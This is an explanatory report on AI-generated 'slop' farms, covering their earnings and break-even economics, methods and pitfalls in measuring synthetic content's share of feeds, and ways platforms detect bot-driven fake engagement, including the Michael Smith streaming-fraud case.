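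BBC reporters investigating AI pictures of invented Holocaust victims found that operators sold or rented established Facebook pages to newcomers. Some of the pages they examined had earlier posed as American fire departments or influencers to build an audience. The reporters gave no prices, but a page's expected earnings set a rough ceiling. If a page made $1,000 a month after costs and Facebook removed a tenth of such pages each month, the page would last ten months on average, so a sensible buyer would pay at most $10,000. If Facebook removed a fifth each month, the ceiling would fall to $5,000.

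People who sell courses on engagement farming earn money whether or not their students succeed. The Sri Lankan network that ISD studied grew around an "online academy" whose owner taught people to target audiences with AI pictures and told them that AI-generated reels go viral up to ten times faster. He claims to have earned $300,000 through his Facebook pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*, but this claim also serves as advertising for his academy. Tang and Wikström describe a growing industry of middlemen like him.

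### What farmers earn

Outsiders can rarely check a farm's accounts, and the BBC could not verify any creator's earnings. The best figures from individual farmers come from people with less to sell. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) includes an interview with a man in Pakistan who ran a page called Britain Today. He had paid other creators to teach him, and said he now taught students for free. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) recounts how researchers spent time with makers of AI videos in China between 2023 and 2025 and asked about their income.

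Two other sources cover groups of accounts. Net Influencer reported estimates by Kapwing, a video-editing company, for 16 AI channels that YouTube later removed or that lost all their videos. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* puts the number of accounts that shared Facebook's payments in 2025 at about 16.2 million.

| Who earned it | Amount | Basis |
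|---|---|---|
| Owner of the Sri Lankan academy | $300,000 in total | Claim by a course seller |
| Pakistani maker of invented history pictures | $20,000 in total | Screenshots he posted |
| Facebook page with 300,000 followers, mainly Western audience | $1,000 a month | Estimate by another Pakistani creator |
| Operator of Britain Today | About $1,500 a month from one page | Interview |
| Some AI-video makers in China | 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month | Statements to researchers |
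| 16 YouTube channels | $9.8 million a year combined | Estimate from public statistics |
| All paid Facebook accounts | About $185 a year on average | Total payments divided by accounts |

Only the last figure is based on money that a platform paid out. It covers every kind of creator, and a few large accounts probably raise the average, so it can't show what a serious farm makes. It does show that getting into the programme does not guarantee much income. The operator of Britain Today reported earning nearly a hundred times the average, but people who earned nothing are less likely to appear in an investigation.

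The amounts also imply very different rates per view. The man with the $20,000 screenshots appeared to have had 1.2 billion views in four months. If all the money came from those views, he earned less than two cents per thousand. The 16 YouTube channels had 4.7 billion lifetime views, so Kapwing's $9.8 million estimate implies a rate of at least $2.07 per thousand. Kapwing took the midpoint of a range from Social Blade, a statistics site without access to YouTube's payment data. Its figure is therefore a guess about earnings, and a view count alone is a poor guide to a farm's income.

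Some of the variation in pay comes from where viewers live. One Pakistani creator told the BBC that Western views were worth eight times as much as Asian ones. This would explain why people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Vietnam make posts about British politics. The operator of Britain Today said he had not understood his own anti-Muslim videos because his English was poor. The Bureau's reporters doubted this because of the pictures in the videos, but he could see which videos got views whether or not he understood them.

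### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A farm publishes 1,000 videos on a platform that pays $0.10 per thousand views. One video reaches a million views, and the others get almost none.

| | Cheap generation | Costlier production |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per video | $0.05 | $5 |
| Cost of 1,000 videos | $50 | $5,000 |
| Revenue from the one hit | $100 | $100 |
| Result | $50 profit | $4,900 loss |
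| Hits needed to break even | 1 in 2,000 videos | 1 in 20 videos |

Revenue averages ten cents a video, so the farm makes money whenever a video costs less than that, even though 999 out of 1,000 fail. Koebler told MPR News (2025) that spammers were trying to "win the algorithmic lottery". Unlike an ordinary lottery ticket, each of the farm's videos costs less than it returns on average. A producer who spends $5 a video needs fifty hits per 1,000 videos to break even, while the farm needs one per 2,000.

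Making more videos also lowers the farm's risk of losing money. If hits are independent, a batch of 1,000 videos will contain none about 37% of the time, and the farm will lose its $50. With 10,000 videos, it expects ten hits and needs five to cover its costs, so it would lose money only about 3% of the time.

The five-cent cost covers generation but not labour. A typical Chinese creator in the ADM+S study made more than 50 videos a week, which leaves at most 48 minutes for each in a 40-hour week. Even at $2 an hour, labour would add up to $1.60 per video, far above the ten-cent limit. At 50 videos a week, the incomes in that study equal roughly 12 to 32 Australian dollars per video, so these creators earned much more per video than the one in the example.

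Lower production costs may not make a farm profitable either. Zeelin, a company that makes videos with AI performers, put its costs at 10% of those for human actors, according to Gizmodo. The same saving would cut the production cost in the example from $5 to $0.50, and the farm would still lose $400. Very cheap generation matters most to farms that earn very little per video and automate nearly everything.

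Payment thresholds can also eliminate the profit. YouTube (2026) announced that from February 2027, a channel will need 10 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days to share in Shorts revenue. A farm with a single hit of one million views would then earn nothing from it. At the example's hit rate, the farm would need to post about 10,000 videos on one channel in 90 days to qualify. The threshold makes it harder to profit from spreading posts over many accounts, but it also excludes human creators with small audiences, and the largest farms would still qualify.

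### When farms compete with everyone else

In the example, other farms can copy the first. As more join, they divide the same audience, and each video's chance of a hit falls. When that chance reaches one in 2,000, a video that costs five cents only breaks even on average.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model how such competition affects what creators make. Each creator produces one item and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g, which means tricks such as clickbait that raise engagement but annoy the user. In their simplest version:

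- engagement = q + g
- user's benefit = q − g/t + α
- creator's cost = q + γg

Here, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of an item that took no effort, and γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement, excluding any that would give the user a negative benefit. The winning creator receives 1, and every creator pays their own costs.

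Gaming raises engagement at a lower cost than quality does, so creators add only enough quality to keep the user from leaving. With t = 2 and α = 1, an item with gaming of 2 needs no quality, one with 4 needs quality of 1, and one with 6 needs quality of 2. Quality and gaming therefore rise together, which is the model's main result.

Making gaming more expensive can therefore lower quality. No creator will spend more than the prize of 1. If gaming is free, that budget covers at most 4 units of gaming with 1 of quality. If gaming costs half as much as quality, the budget covers only 2 units of gaming, which need no quality to offset them. Immorlica and colleagues also show that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, and can leave users worse off than random recommendations. These results show what can happen under particular conditions, and a real platform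 can't observe quality directly.

The test of the main result used survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, with the anger in a tweet as a measure of gaming and its likes as a measure of quality. In the engagement-ranked feed, anger and likes had a weak positive correlation of 0.13. This is not much of a test, because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and angry tweets might attract more of them without being any better.

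Farms also violate some of the model's assumptions. They publish thousands of items, while each creator in the model makes one. More importantly, users in the model judge an item correctly before deciding whether to consume it. Someone who thinks a generated wood carving is real enjoys admiring the craftsman's skill, even though the farm paid for no skilled work. A farm that fools people can therefore skip the quality that an honest clickbait writer would have to supply, so the model fits sensational headlines better than fake carvings.

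### What the platforms gain and lose

YouTube keeps its share of a video's advertising revenue no matter who made the video. Several platforms, or their parent companies, also supply the tools used to make the content. The operator of Britain Today mentioned Grok, from the company behind X, and Whisk, Google's image generator. A tutorial he recommended used Google's Gemini and the editor CapCut, which belongs to TikTok's parent company. Meta told 404 Media that it encourages creators to use AI for "high-quality content". *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes platforms that promote AI while struggling to limit the content made with it.

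Some payment schemes also shift the cost of farming to other creators. YouTube puts a fixed percentage of Premium subscription revenue into a pool and divides it among creators according to views and watch time. A farm that captures some of that watch time takes money mainly from the other creators, as in music streaming fraud, and costs YouTube little directly.

Views of AI slop may replace views of other content rather than add to them. If the viewer would otherwise have watched a cookery video, the platform gains nothing, and it loses if the slop makes that person close the app sooner. Advertisers may also object if their names appear beside invented news. Cinque concludes that Meta's payment and safety systems can work against each other, but found no evidence that Meta intends to fund extremism.

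Platforms' spending also suggests they value established creators. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) offers $1,000 a month for three months to people with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and $3,000 to those with over a million. By comparison, the average paid Facebook account earns about $15 a month. YouTube depends on record companies and musicians. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* that it began excluding fully AI-made tracks from subscription payments in December 2026.

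Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) reports that views of original Reels, and time spent watching them, roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. This does not establish that limiting low-effort posts benefits Meta commercially, because Meta was deliberately giving original Reels more reach, which would increase views even if users had no preference for them. Meta's definition of "original" is also aimed at copying, so a farm's newly generated video might well meet it. A better test, which only the platforms can run, would hide AI slop from a random group of users for several months, then compare their time on the app and the advertising revenue they generate with everyone else's.

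## Measuring how much synthetic content a feed shows

How much AI slop harms a platform depends partly on how much of it people see. Published estimates of the AI-made share of online posts run from under 5% to nearly 60%. Much of that variation arises because studies count different things on different platforms, so interpreting each percentage requires checking what it is a percentage of.

### Three shares of the same platform

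A platform's *share of uploads* is the fraction of newly published items that are synthetic. Its *exposure share* is the fraction of items shown to users that are synthetic, counting an item every time someone sees it. Its *share of engagement* is the fraction of likes, comments and other reactions that go to synthetic items. The three shares can differ widely, as in this invented example of one day on a video platform.

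| | Synthetic | Human | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Views | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| Reactions | 9,000 | 36,000 | 20% |

Synthetic videos averaged 250 views and human videos 1,500, but viewers reacted to the synthetic ones more than twice as often (9% of views against 4%). As a result, synthetic videos made up 40% of the uploads moderators deal with, 10% of the views, and 20% of the reactions. Any of these figures could accurately be reported as the platform's AI share, but the 20% is the relevant one for a model that learns only from reactions.

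AI's share of new content can differ from its share of what people see. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that AI wrote close to half of new articles on the web, but that humans wrote 86% of Google Search results, according to Axios' *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*. Similarly, *Dream machine* (2026) reports that AI music made up 44% of new uploads to Deezer in April 2026, but its share of listening may be different.

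### What a new account sees

The simplest way to observe a feed is to open a new account, scroll and count. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, using data from October 2025, classified the first 500 YouTube Shorts that a new account received. It counted 104 as AI-generated (21%) and 165 as "brainrot" (33%), its term for nonsensical, compulsive, low-quality video. The first 16 videos were neither. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, also from Kapwing, repeated the test on TikTok using data from May 2026 and counted 294 of 500 videos as AI slop (59%). Kapwing sells video-editing tools and gains publicity from striking figures about online video.

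Such a test measures the exposure share of one account during one run of scrolling. To apply the result to new users in general, one needs a margin of error. For 500 independently drawn videos, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 500) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

That would put the YouTube figure between about 17% and 25%. But YouTube chose all 500 videos for the same account, so they are not independent.

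Some of the dependence is between neighbouring videos, and this part may be small. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran automated accounts, each with a set interest. In the feeds of accounts interested in food, the next video was about food 56% of the time after a food video and 49.7% of the time after any other video. On its own, a link that weak would widen the margin of error by less than a tenth.

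Differences between whole accounts matter far more. If each account contributes m videos, and a fraction ρ of the variation lies between accounts, then n videos are worth only about:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent videos

Suppose ρ is 0.05. Then 500 videos from one account give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the margin of error around 21% grows to 18 percentage points. The same 500 videos spread over 20 accounts would give about as much information as 227 independent ones, with a margin of 5 points. The 0.05 is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate ρ from a single account. Kapwing also tested the two platforms seven months apart, which further weakens its comparison.

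### Why an established user's feed differs

TikTok starts new users on popular videos meant for a broad audience, then adjusts the feed to what they do. Baumann and colleagues ran accounts that each had an interest, such as gaming or food. The accounts rewatched and liked videos that matched their interest and followed the creators. TikTok began clearly favouring that interest after about 66 videos on average for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to gaming accounts and 52% of those shown to food accounts matched their interest.

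By the 500th video, a test account's feed may no longer resemble a new user's. Someone counting AI videos has to watch each one long enough to judge it, and odd or ambiguous clips take longest. TikTok's recommender could treat that extra watch time as a sign of interest and show more clips like them. AI Forensics used this effect deliberately when it trained a profile to find AI accounts. Kapwing did not report how long its staff watched each video, so the size of the effect in its test is unknown. It was probably weaker than for Baumann and colleagues' accounts, which also liked videos and followed other accounts.

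New accounts also generate only a small share of a platform's views. If they generated 2% of views and 59% of the videos they were shown were synthetic, compared with 10% for established users, the platform-wide exposure share would be 11%. The DSA's Blind Spot, an audit of advertising on TikTok, recommends longer-established test accounts for this reason.

 As *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) also points out, test accounts usually have a single interest, while real people have several that overlap.

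Saffari and Pierri (2026) used a better design in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*. They studied harmful videos, but their method would also work for synthetic ones. They ran three accounts for each combination of three countries and four ages, and collected 36,971 videos. Among accounts registered as 19 years old that only scrolled, the estimated share of harmful videos was 22.5% in France, 38.4% in Sweden and 48.6% in Italy. An audit with a single account could have produced any of these figures. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) adds account cloning, in which researchers copy an account with an existing history and change one thing in the copy.

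### What volunteers see

Volunteers can share records of their own feeds, a method called data donation. This lets researchers study established users with real habits and compare groups of people. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used donated data to estimate that political posts made up about 18% of users' potential exposure, meaning the posts available to them from sources they had chosen. Measuring the share of actual exposure also requires a record of which posts appeared on screen.

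The best-known figures of this kind for AI text come from Pangram's *AI Detector Chrome Extension*. Pangram sells AI detection, so alarming results help its business. Users who opted in shared scans of 1,002,627 posts on five platforms, and Pangram's model flagged 13.8% as AI-generated, PPC Land reported in July 2026. The figures exclude posts under 50 words. The Decoder published the breakdown by length.

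| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

The widely quoted 41% therefore covers only LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, gave it as a share of all LinkedIn posts. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the scanned items and 62% of the flagged ones, which implies an overall LinkedIn rate of about 26%. That doesn't quite fit the table, where the two LinkedIn figures can't average less than 30%, but the overall rate is clearly below 41%.

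Pangram also counted each post once, however many participants saw it, so its percentages are shares of distinct posts rather than shares of views. If 41 AI posts were each seen once and 59 human posts were each seen three times, AI would make up 41% of the posts but only 19% of the views (41 ÷ 218).

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the results were probably a "lower bound", because people who install a detector are more likely to mute AI posters. This is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text. The sample also leaves out anyone who reads LinkedIn only on a phone app. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* disclosed that Pangram had once advertised with the outlet.

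Originality.ai, another detection company, classified 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts from 99 influential profiles as likely AI. If each profile's author used AI either always or never, the sample would be only as informative as 99 independent posts, and its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points instead of 1.7. The result supports Pangram's finding that AI text is common in long LinkedIn posts but doesn't confirm the exact rate.

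Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector*, an extension for an academic study, records how much AI content appears in consenting participants' X and LinkedIn feeds and how they engage with it. The study could fill the gap by measuring AI content's share of both exposure and engagement for the same people.

### Random samples and keyword searches

A random sample of everything published gives an estimate of the synthetic share of uploads, or of what is still available, that doesn't depend on what any feed shows. Researchers can take such a sample of the open web because Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives it. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026.

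Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Much of the difference comes from older pages, which chatbots could not have written, though only 10% to 15% of pages had a date.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, drew 5.1 million pages from the same archive and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. One month's growth can't explain the gap between this estimate and Pew's 10%. Search Engine Journal noted that Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues covered every language, left out pages with little text and corrected for detector errors.

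They also found less AI text on the sites that other important sites link to most, with 11.6% of pages in the most central group compared with 27.5% in the least central. If people spend more time on well-connected sites, AI text's share of what they read is lower than its share of pages.

Social platforms offer no public archive to sample from, so researchers search for keywords instead. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. They judged 177 (35%) to be at least partly generated or manipulated. But a fifth of the 500 came from searches for terms such as "aigenerated", and most of the rest came from searches on subjects such as war and elections. The researchers warn against treating their figures as platform-wide rates. They also cite an AI Forensics audit from June 2025, in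 which about 25% of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI content.

These audits make it plausible that synthetic posts are common, but they can't be used to check Kapwing's 21% and 59% because none of them counted AI videos in new users' feeds. Kapwing's second count didn't use new users' feeds either. Kapwing staff checked 10,742 videos on TikTok's tag pages and classed 57.4% of those in the Kids category as slop, compared with 1.3% in Fashion. Tag pages show only a selection of videos, so the Kids figure doesn't establish that most TikTok videos aimed at children are slop.

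If view counts are available, researchers can also estimate synthetic content's share of views from a random sample of posts by weighting each post by its views. But a few posts get most of the views, and a modest random sample will usually miss them. Sampling views instead of posts would solve this, but only the platforms have the records needed.

### What platforms disclose

A platform could calculate all three shares from its own logs, at least for the synthetic posts it can recognize. Most publish totals that can't be used to calculate any of them. TikTok said by November 2025 that it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated, which means little without the number of videos it checked or how often people saw the labelled ones. LinkedIn said it had blocked "billions" of automation attempts within a couple of months, according to Fortune (2026). Blocked posts never reached a feed,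 so this figure measures attempted abuse.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted 153 million statements under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. A statement in this category does not establish that the platform restricted the content because it was synthetic. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that, of the four platforms they studied, only Instagram and X seemed to use the category.

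Labels also undercount synthetic posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools, and the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads within a day. Of the 43 realistic deepfakes they found through searches on sensitive subjects, only 14 had a platform label. A rising number of labels may therefore reflect better detection, more disclosure by creators or more AI content.

### Correcting for detector errors

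Every method except a complete disclosure by creators needs some way to recognize synthetic content. A detector's *sensitivity* is the fraction of AI items it flags, and its *specificity* is the fraction of human items it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share mixes correct flags with false ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen formula:

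true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a flagged share of 41% implies that (0.41 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 42%, of posts are synthetic. A flagged share of 6% implies that only (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 1%, are synthetic, because most of the flagged posts are false positives.

| Per 1,000 posts | Correct flags | False flags | AI posts missed | True share |
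|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 flagged | 381 | 29 | 42 | 42% |
| 60 flagged | 11 | 49 | 1 | 1% |

In the first row, the false flags and the missed posts nearly cancel out. In the second, people made almost all the posts, so a 5% error rate produces more false flags than there are AI posts. When the detector flags fewer than 5% of posts, the formula gives a negative number, a limit that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes. Researchers usually report a negative result as zero, but it can also mean that the error rates they used are wrong.

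Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on text written before ChatGPT, since almost any flag on that text must be false. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. It flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages from those years and 1.03% from early 2026, so perhaps half of the recent .edu flags are mistakes.

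Pangram puts its commercial model's false-positive rate at one in 10,000. If that holds for LinkedIn posts, false flags barely affect the 41% figure, and any AI text the model missed would make the true figure higher. But accuracy on one collection of texts may not carry over to another. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested other detectors on single social media posts and scored each by the chance that it would rank a random AI post above a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector scored 0.97 on the researchers' own data and 0.71 on an outside collection.

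Error rates can also differ between the groups being compared. Visokay and colleagues estimated them separately for each language, and also broke down false positives by type of site and length of text. One detector they tested caught only 15% of AI text in a multilingual benchmark, so they used it only for English. When Saffari and Pierri corrected their results by country, the share of harmful videos became higher for French accounts representing 40-year-olds than for the equivalent Italian accounts, at about 49% against 38%.

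The correction is itself uncertain because researchers estimate the error rates from limited tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula on pairs of peer-review comments, with a classifier that had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 test pairs. That result is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 9%, a range wide enough to change the result when few items are flagged. To account for this uncertainty, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the error rates and resampling whole papers rather than single pairs. A feed study with more than one account could resample whole accounts in the same way.

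Human classifications need to be checked as carefully as software's. Rijsbosch and colleagues had two or three people classify every post, and they disagreed often enough to need discussion. They also found no clear sign of AI in five posts that turned out to have a platform's AI label. Kapwing reported no comparable check on its staff's judgments.

### Labelling "AI-made", "low-quality" and "farmed" separately

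Kapwing defines AI slop as careless, low-quality content made with automatic tools and distributed to farm views or sway opinion. Applying this definition requires judging the content's quality, how it was made and why it was distributed, and each judgment needs different evidence.

| Label | What it means | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | Generative AI produced all or most of the item | The file, its provenance data, the creator's disclosure |
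| Low-quality | The item fails written standards of care or accuracy | Ratings of the item by several people |
| Farmed | Someone published it in bulk to collect reactions | The account's history, output and links to other accounts |

Farming is a pattern in what an account or network does, so it can't be identified from a single video. Kapwing counted a TikTok video as slop if it had obvious AI-generated visuals, or if it was a low-quality compilation with an AI script and voice. This definition would include a biology teacher's careful AI animation but exclude a compilation of stolen clips with a human narrator. The 59% figure therefore mainly measures visible AI use and doesn't establish how many of the videos came from farms.

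The labels used for the YouTube figures are easily confused. Kapwing reported 104 AI-generated videos and 165 brainrot videos but not how many were both, so the two groups together could make up anywhere from 33% to 54% of the feed. In its later TikTok report, Kapwing called the same 104 videos "AI brainrot". PPC Land described the brainrot as "a further 33%", as if no video belonged to both groups, and in another headline called a third of the Shorts feed AI-generated slop.

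Mixing the labels "AI-made" and "farmed" also makes it impossible to judge whether a countermeasure works. If a platform removed every engagement farm while ordinary users started using the same video generators, the AI-made share of its feed could rise even as the farmed share fell to zero.

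## Telling fake engagement from human engagement

Identifying synthetic posts does not show whether the engagement with them is human. Fifty thousand likes on a generated picture could come from fifty thousand people or from one program running many accounts. Platforms need to tell the difference because public counts, payments and training data all depend on those likes.

### Where fake engagement comes from

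Automated accounts are usually the cheapest source of fake engagement. A program logs in to each account and plays, likes, follows or comments on command. Paid clickers charge a small fee per task, and members of exchange groups give likes in return for likes. Language models write replies for bots, paid clickers and group members to post, but they don't click on anything.

| Source | Typical trace | Innocent behaviour that looks similar |
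|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Regular timing, activity at all hours | A shop that leaves music playing |
| Paid clickers | The same accounts serve unrelated customers | Colleagues who share an office network |
| Exchange groups | Members react mostly to one another | Friends or fan clubs |
| Language-model replies | Fast, fluent comments on any subject | People who use a chatbot to translate |

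Exchange groups are especially hard to find because their members are real people with ordinary friends and histories. A member may use an account sincerely all day and trade likes for ten minutes in the evening, so judging each action separately would be more accurate than labeling the whole account real or fake.

Some buyers may not think of the practice as cheating. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, companies that promote bots to musicians present them as a valid way to build a following.

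### How automated replies keep a thread going

Comments can help a post more than likes because they invite replies. A reply loop begins when automated accounts comment on a new post. Their comments make it look active and may raise its ranking score, so more people see it and some comment too. A program replies to those people, they receive notifications, and some return to continue the conversation, which gives the program more comments to answer.

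Suppose a farm starts with 20 automated comments. Every automated comment leads to 0.3 human comments on average, and every human comment draws two automated replies. If A is the final number of automated comments and H the number of human ones, then:

A = 20 + 2H and H = 0.3A

In this example, the thread ends up with 50 automated comments and 15 human ones. The human comments are sincere, and a platform could keep them while deleting the automated ones, but nobody would have written them without the bots. If the bots posted four replies to each human comment instead of two, the thread would keep growing until people lost interest.

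There is little evidence that such loops are common, and much of it comes from users' impressions. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned AI slop and found 19 instances of people describing suspicious or artificial engagement. One person reported a bot that had left the same comment on two videos and collected thousands of likes, which pushed the comment to the top of both. These users were already complaining about slop, and Li and Banks did not check whether the accounts these users suspected were bots.

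There is better evidence that coordinated accounts retweet early. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, studied retweets during the United Kingdom's 2019 general election. Coordinated accounts retweeted sooner than others, and slightly more people joined the chain of retweets after them. Links between coordinated and ordinary accounts levelled off at about half of all links in a chain, so adding more coordinated accounts brought no further gain.

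Those differences don't prove that the coordinated accounts caused people to retweet. Twitter's data did not show which retweet prompted which, so the researchers reconstructed the chains from who followed whom. Keen supporters of a party might also retweet early and have friends who would have shared the post anyway.

### The Michael Smith case

The clearest documented case of synthetic content combined with fake engagement comes from music streaming. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated tracks, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026). He used bots to play them, running up to 10,000 accounts at a time, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). The scheme lasted from 2017 to 2024. It brought in $8,091,843.64 in royalties, according to Novaknown's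 *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026).

Smith's bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If those streams were split evenly among 10,000 accounts, each account played about 270 songs a day, which is more than 13 hours of listening at three minutes a song. But if they were spread over 200,000 songs, each song had only about 13 plays a day. With only 50 songs, each would have needed 1.6 million plays that month, which would be far easier to notice. Using AI to generate so many songs made each song's play count unremarkable, but it didn't make the accounts look like ordinary listeners.

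Novaknown reports that a music distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned him in October that it would withdraw his releases. He called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy". *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a prosecutor later told the court Smith had lied when streaming services questioned him. The payments continued for about six years after the first warning, so at least part of the failure was in how companies responded to their suspicions.

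On March 19, 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. Smith agreed to return the $8 million. Cooke describes this as the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, although Denmark had already prosecuted one.

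His lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on artists or songwriters. Streaming services divide a pool of revenue in proportion to plays, so the effect on any one musician can indeed be tiny. If a service divides $1 million among 100 million streams and a fraudster adds one million fake ones, a musician with 10,000 streams receives $99.01 instead of $100, and the fraudster collects $9,901. A musician is unlikely to notice losing 99 cents, but together the musicians lose the full $9,901.

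### What Deezer's figures show

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most complete figures on AI music and fraud. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In January 2026 it announced figures for fraud across its whole catalogue (Deezer, 2026).

| Measure | Deezer's figure |
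|---|---|
| AI tracks' share of uploads, January 2026 | About 39% |
| AI tracks' share of uploads, October 2026 | More than 50% on peak days |
| AI tracks' share of streams | 1% to 3% |
| Fraudulent share of AI tracks' streams, 2025 | Up to 85%, depending on the month |
| Fraudulent share of all streams, 2025 | 8% |

The 50% figure applies only to peak days. In January, 60,000 AI tracks a day made up 39% of uploads, which implies about 94,000 other tracks a day. If the number of other tracks has not changed, 90,000 AI tracks would make up about 49% of uploads on an ordinary day.

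The 85% figure is likewise a monthly peak, and Deezer's policy may raise it. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, so fewer people come across them by chance, while bots can still play whatever their operators choose. If a service recommended the same tracks, more people would probably listen to them and the fraudulent share would be lower. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

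At least two-thirds of the fraudulent streams that Deezer detected in 2025 went to music that was not fully AI-generated. Fraud made up 8% of all streams. Even if fully AI-generated tracks had received 3% of streams all year, and 85% of those had been fraudulent every month, their fraudulent streams would have made up about 2.6% of all streams. A service that looked for fraud only among these tracks would therefore have missed most of it.

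### Finding accounts that act together

A single like carries almost no information about whether it is fake, so investigators look for patterns across many actions and accounts.

Investigators can look for coordinated accounts by counting how often the same two accounts act within a few seconds of each other. Suppose the same 1,000 accounts like two posts, each over ten hours. If they liked the posts at random moments, about 280 of the 499,500 possible pairs would like the first post within ten seconds of each other. On average, only 0.15 pairs would do so on both posts, so a few dozen repeated matches would be strong evidence of a common program. Real likes also bunch together after a notification or a television broadcast, so investigators should estimate the chance rate from comparable genuine posts.

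The timing of a single account's actions can also reveal that it is automated. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots*, removed automated requests from the logs of Botometer, an Indiana University service that rates how automated a Twitter account appears. One rule removed users who made more than ten requests with a typical gap of less than ten seconds, which is too short for a person to read the results. This rule would also have caught 90% of the users whom Elmas had already removed for making more than 500 requests in a day.

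**Repeated action on the same items.** Cinelli and colleagues began with 11 million tweets. They listed the tweets that each account had retweeted, and gave less weight to popular tweets, because unrelated people often share those. A common form of this weighting is:

weight of a tweet = log(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that retweeted it)

They then compared every pair of accounts using cosine similarity, which here ranges from 0 for no tweets in common to 1 for identical lists. For example, two accounts in a group of 1,000 might each have retweeted one popular tweet, shared by 500 accounts, and one obscure tweet, shared by four. Their similarity is 0.98 if they have only the obscure tweet in common, but 0.02 if they have only the popular one in common.

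The researchers kept the strongest 1% of links between accounts and labelled the linked accounts coordinated. A percentage cut-off always labels some accounts as coordinated, even on a platform that has no coordination. The method also can't distinguish a click farm from a fan club or a political party's volunteers. Cinelli and colleagues stress that coordination and automation are separate properties, and cite research that found little or no correlation between them.

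**Shared devices and networks.** Platforms, unlike outside investigators, can check which accounts use the same phone, browser or internet connection. Fifty accounts on one phone would be suspicious, but fifty on one connection might belong to students in a hall of residence. As with retweets, a shared device or connection is stronger evidence that two accounts are linked when few other accounts share it.

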